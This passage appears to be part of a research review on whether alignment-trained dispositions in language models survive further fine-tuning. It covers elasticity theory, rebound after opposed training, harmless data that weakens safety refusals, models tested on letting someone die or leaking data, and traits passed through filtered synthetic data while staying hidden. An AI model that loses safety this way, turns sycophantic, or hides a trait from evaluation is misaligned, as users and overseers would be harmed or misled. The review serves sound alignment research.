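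The team also fine-tuned models that write short children's stories to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Some of the fine-tuning methods had left many twists in place, so the fairest comparison uses the method that cut them to 12% of stories, the same starting rate as a control model whose pre-training contained no twists. After 30 steps of the new training, twists appeared in 44% to 56% of the fine-tuned models' stories, depending on the earlier learning rate, and in 31% of the control's. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

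This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it, but weaker evidence about dispositions. An assistant that stops deleting files carelessly can still delete them, so the survival of the old ability doesn't make the new disposition superficial. The speed at which the old tendency came back is more relevant, and its head start was real but temporary. Jain and colleagues warn that unrelated fine-tuning could also remove a wrapper, but these experiments used training meant to bring the old behaviour back. The wrappers also depended on low learning rates, a tenth or a hundredth of the pre-training rate. A higher rate could change the underlying computation if the data contained no shortcut.

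Traits a model acquires before post-training may survive it, much as earlier abilities do. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona directions from early in pre-training still steer the post-trained model.

### Why the smaller dataset might lose

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a general explanation for why alignment would be fragile, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, where text takes fewer bits if the model assigns it a higher probability. Training on several datasets then amounts to finding one code that suits them all, and a huge dataset influences that code much more than a tiny one.

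Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small amount of new data. Ji and colleagues derive that, as D₃ grows, the model's fit to D₂ changes faster than its fit to D₁ by a factor proportional to |D₁| / |D₂|, the ratio of their sizes. In other words, apart from a constant,

size of D₁ × change in fit to D₁ = size of D₂ × change in fit to D₂

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker one stretches further.

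Suppose the pre-training data has 10 trillion tokens and the alignment data has 10 million, a ratio of a million to one. If new training raises the model's loss on pre-training text by a ten-millionth of a bit per token, then under the law its loss on alignment text rises by a tenth of a bit per token. Over a 200-token answer that adds up to 20 bits, which makes the exact answer about a million times less likely. Over 200 tokens of pre-training text, the increase is 0.00002 bits, which is too small to notice.

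The derivation assumes the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pre-training and usually doesn't revisit the old data. It also assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow the same heavy-tailed curve (a Pareto distribution), independently of the other datasets. Ji and colleagues name the choice of curve as their main theoretical limitation.

The effect of new data depends heavily on how the datasets overlap. If no response could come from more than one dataset, new data amounting to 1% of the total would lower the probability of every old response in a jointly trained model by about 1%, whether that response came from the dataset with trillions of tokens or the one with millions. The inverse law therefore describes one idealised situation, and the factor of a million isn't a forecast for any real model.

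### Falling faster from a higher start

Elasticity predicts resistance and rebound, regardless of the exact law. Resistance means that a pre-trained model tends to keep its original behaviour, and rebound means that an aligned model quickly returns to that behaviour when further training opposes its alignment.

To test resistance to further training, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during one pass of supervised fine-tuning and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier answers, and earlier checkpoints on later answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The gap was clear in some comparisons (0.159 against 0.202) and negligible in others (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions used different target texts, so the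 loss may have been lower because the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

To test for rebound, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more examples in the first stage began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of the other models. The decline slowed after an early drop, which was steeper in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

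This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a disposition durable by training it for longer. The inverse law doesn't explain it, because the law only compares two datasets. The spring analogy and the Bayesian illustration both imply the opposite result. A larger alignment set would be a stiffer spring, which the same force should stretch less, and 40 examples of a new character take more contrary evidence to reverse than 30 do.

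A disposition that weakens faster under further training doesn't necessarily disappear sooner. Suppose two models score 90 and 60, and each loses a tenth of its score at every step. The first model loses 9 points at the first step and the second loses 6, but the first always scores higher. It is harder to explain why the more heavily trained models in Ji's experiments ended up scoring lower than the less trained ones.

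Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found a weaker version of the pattern. Their models returned quickly to the starting level regardless of how long the first stage of training lasted. The rebound also occurred in both directions, with safe models becoming unsafe after training on unsafe answers and misaligned models recovering after a few steps on good ones. Rao and colleagues found that part of such a recovery can come from surface features like answer length.

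Huang and colleagues trace the strength of the rebound partly to how varied the training answers are. In the simplest case of their theory, where aligned and misaligned answers never share a next token,

rebound = −s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵢ²

Here s is the probability of an aligned answer, aᵢ is the probability of next token i among the aligned answers, and bᵢ is its probability among the misaligned ones. A negative rebound works against alignment. If s is 0.9 and misaligned answers start with one of ten equally likely tokens, Σ bᵢ² is 0.1. If every aligned answer starts with the same token, Σ aᵢ² is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If the aligned answers also start with one of ten equally likely tokens, the rebound is −0.08, about a tenth as strong.

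To test this, the researchers trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Among models that started with equal safety rates, those with narrower training lost their safety faster, even when the later training used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The researchers couldn't measure the theory's forces directly in full-sized models, so the results match the theory only qualitatively. But they suggest that the effect of training on 1,000 varied refusals would last longer than that of training on 1,000 copies of "I can't help with that".

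### Training with another purpose

The Alpaca result belongs to a different kind of test, in which nobody is trying to undo the earlier training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the harmless examples that most weaken safety training. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They chose examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example would change the model's weights. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

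| Later training on 3,000 harmless examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, where the aligned model would have written much more. Training on them left the models' predictions closer to the pre-trained version's and further from the aligned version's than training on the median group did, as elasticity would predict. The evidence on the direction of the gradients is weaker, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in the final layer and no correlation in the middle layers.

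Every row except the top one has the same number of examples, so a claim that a disposition survived 3,000 further examples means little without a description of those examples.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested something closer to a disposition than refusals in chat, which are a narrow behaviour. It used two versions of Qwen3-32B released by Li, Wichers and colleagues. One had been trained only on alignment chats, and the other had been trained on documents about its principles before the chats. Both then went through further SFT on general questions unrelated to those principles. The test put the models in fictional situations where they could let someone die or leak data.

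The extra training made both versions worse. At its lowest point, the chat-only version had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen3-32B, and the version with documents had lost 39%. In a hypothetical case where alignment training had cut the rate of misbehaviour from 50% to 5%, losing 88% of that gain would raise the rate to about 45%, and losing 39% would raise it to about 23%. Meanwhile, the models' scores on difficult science questions recovered from a drop caused by the alignment training, so a developer who measured only ability would have thought the extra training was going well.

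Each of these two results comes from a single training run. The further training also wasn't completely neutral, because the student model wrote its answers. If the original Qwen3-32B wrote them, as it did in a related experiment in the same paper, the training partly taught the model to reproduce its earlier behaviour. In that related experiment, mixing Qwen's own answers into the alignment training preserved the new behaviour, but adding them afterwards weakened it.

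De la Fuente and Conmy also compared behaviour trained with LoRA to behaviour trained with full fine-tuning, and the two survived similar further training about equally well. They call this result only suggestive, but it agrees with other evidence that the number of trained weights is a poor guide to how deep a change is.

Later training doesn't always erode a disposition this much. The gains that Kutasov and colleagues measured lasted through RL that rewarded harmlessness, and the effects of Tice and colleagues' documents lasted through ordinary post-training. De la Fuente and Conmy tested only SFT, so RL for coding may erode a disposition at a different rate.

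### Passing a trait to a successor

Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, so a trait can pass from one model to another. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, asked whether traits grow stronger as they are passed on. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The team gave models one of seven traits: mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, misanthropy or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. Each model then wrote the training data for the next.

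In the supervised experiments, each new model started from the original model, so a trait could pass to it only through the training data. Most traits held steady or faded. With enough data, bliss persisted for at least 20 cycles but did not get stronger. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than the first trained model's. This happened in 12 of the 270 trials in which models learned from documents instead of chats.

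The increases were rare and hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth cycle when that model was trained on 26. When only the later random seeds changed and the first model stayed the same, the increase recurred in none of ten attempts for superstitious optimism and five of ten for sycophancy. It never recurred with a newly trained first model. The writing also usually got worse when a trait grew, and the most optimistic model ended up producing mostly lucky emojis.

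Repeated preference optimization was the exception. Each model started from its predecessor's weights, and DPO trained it to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew over many cycles, sometimes to an extreme. The text often stayed fairly coherent, though sentences became much shorter. The growth mostly disappeared when every cycle started from the original model instead.

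The difference makes sense, because copying loses a little each time, while repeatedly preferring the newer model keeps pushing in one direction. A company that keeps updating one model on user ratings could make it steadily more sycophantic if users like agreement. These experiments were small, with 12 test questions per trait. The DPO loop also rewarded the trait itself, so it shows how a disposition can build up, but not whether one would survive DPO for another purpose.

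In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, using 90 examples each. Each copy then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter removed every visible sign of the preference by keeping only answers made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had it write sequences to train the next copy, and continued this way for ten generations.

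The original model never named an owl in 300 answers to questions about choosing an animal, whereas the three teachers always did. The first generation of students, who had seen only numbers, named owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. An internal measure fell much less. For each test prompt, the team took the difference between a student's hidden state and the original model's, and measured how far it went in the direction in which the other two lineages' teachers had moved:

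trace = v · (h_student − h_original)

In one of the later layers, the first generation's trace was about 74% of the teacher's, and the tenth generation's was 57.5%. The trace shrank by about 7% with each doubling of the number of generations. If that trend continued, it would be 45% of the teacher's after 100 generations. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear or settle at a low level. The team had also chosen two of the three lineages because unusually many of their number sequences passed the filter, so the trait might fade sooner in other lineages.

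### When behaviour and the internal trace disagree

A trace of 57.5% and a behaviour rate of 21.1% don't contradict each other, because a model's output isn't proportional to its internal state. To name an owl, the model has to favour "owl" over every other animal, and a moderate preference may rarely be enough. A logistic curve is a simple way to picture this:

share of answers naming an owl = 1 / (1 + e^(6.55 − 9.1z))

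where z is the trace as a share of the teacher's. The two constants make the curve pass through the first and tenth generations. Vo and colleagues didn't fit such a curve, and it is only an illustration, but it also comes close to the two models that weren't used to set it.

| Model | Trace z | Curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Tenth generation | 0.575 | 21% | 21.1% |
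| First generation | about 0.745 | 56% | 55.6% |
| Teacher | 1 | 93% | 100% |

On a curve like this, a trait can be almost invisible while a substantial trace remains. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation students never named an owl in 180 answers. Their trace was still positive on all 20 test prompts, at 26% to 29% of the teacher's. A control model with no owl-loving ancestor had essentially no trace.

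The remaining trace could also produce the behaviour. When the team shifted the original model's hidden states in the direction in which each tenth-generation student differed from it, the original model named owls in 18.9% of answers with no system prompt. However, the shift was nearly as large as the hidden state itself, so this doesn't show that the students were close to naming owls.

Huang's experiments with safety models gave similar evidence to Jain's with counting models. Huang and colleagues trained models on a behaviour, reversed it, and selected checkpoints whose scores had returned to about the original level. The models that had originally trained longer on the behaviour relearned it faster. A simple pull towards pre-training doesn't explain why models with equal scores would relearn at different speeds. The result also means that realigning a misaligned model may leave it easier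 to misalign again.

A disposition is what a model tends to do, so a student model that never names an owl without a system prompt has lost that disposition in that setting. But it may need much less training than the original model to get the disposition back. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the behaviour occurs in the settings where people will use it. If they plan to fine-tune the model again, they also need to know how quickly old behaviour returns.

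### Which kind of survival counts

Unrelated training is the best test of whether a disposition will last in ordinary use. If the file assistant still asks before irreversible deletions after a customer has trained it on tax forms, its caution has survived the kind of change that most models go through. The evidence so far suggests that training on alignment chats alone often doesn't make a disposition last, and that varied answers and earlier training on principles help.

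Opposed training measures how hard the caution is to remove on purpose. This matters when anyone can download the weights, but enough opposed training can remove almost any behaviour. That alone is not a good reason to call a disposition superficial, and a developer who had trained the wrong disposition would want to be able to remove it. It is more useful to compare how many reckless examples it takes to make the cautious assistant and the model it came from careless. If the original model needs 200 and the cautious one needs 2,000, the earlier training has increased resistance tenfold, whereas it has added almost no resistance if both need 200.

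Inheritance experiments provide the least evidence about whether the model that first had a disposition would keep it. In the supervised chains, every successor starts from fresh weights, so the result depends on how much of the trait gets into the data and how well a new model picks it up. A careful assistant could stay careful while writing tax answers that teach its successor nothing about caution. A fondness for owls can pass through ten generations of models trained on numbers, even though changing the system prompt is enough to suppress it.

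*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) suppresses a bad behaviour, then retrains some copies of the model on the data that originally caused it and others on up to 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, testing for the behaviour along the way. The same design would suit the file assistant well. Running both kinds of training on the same starting model would show whether caution that resists deliberate removal also survives unrelated training. It might not, because a disposition could withstand training aimed directly at file deletion and still fade under thousands of short tax answers that never give the model a reason to stop and ask.
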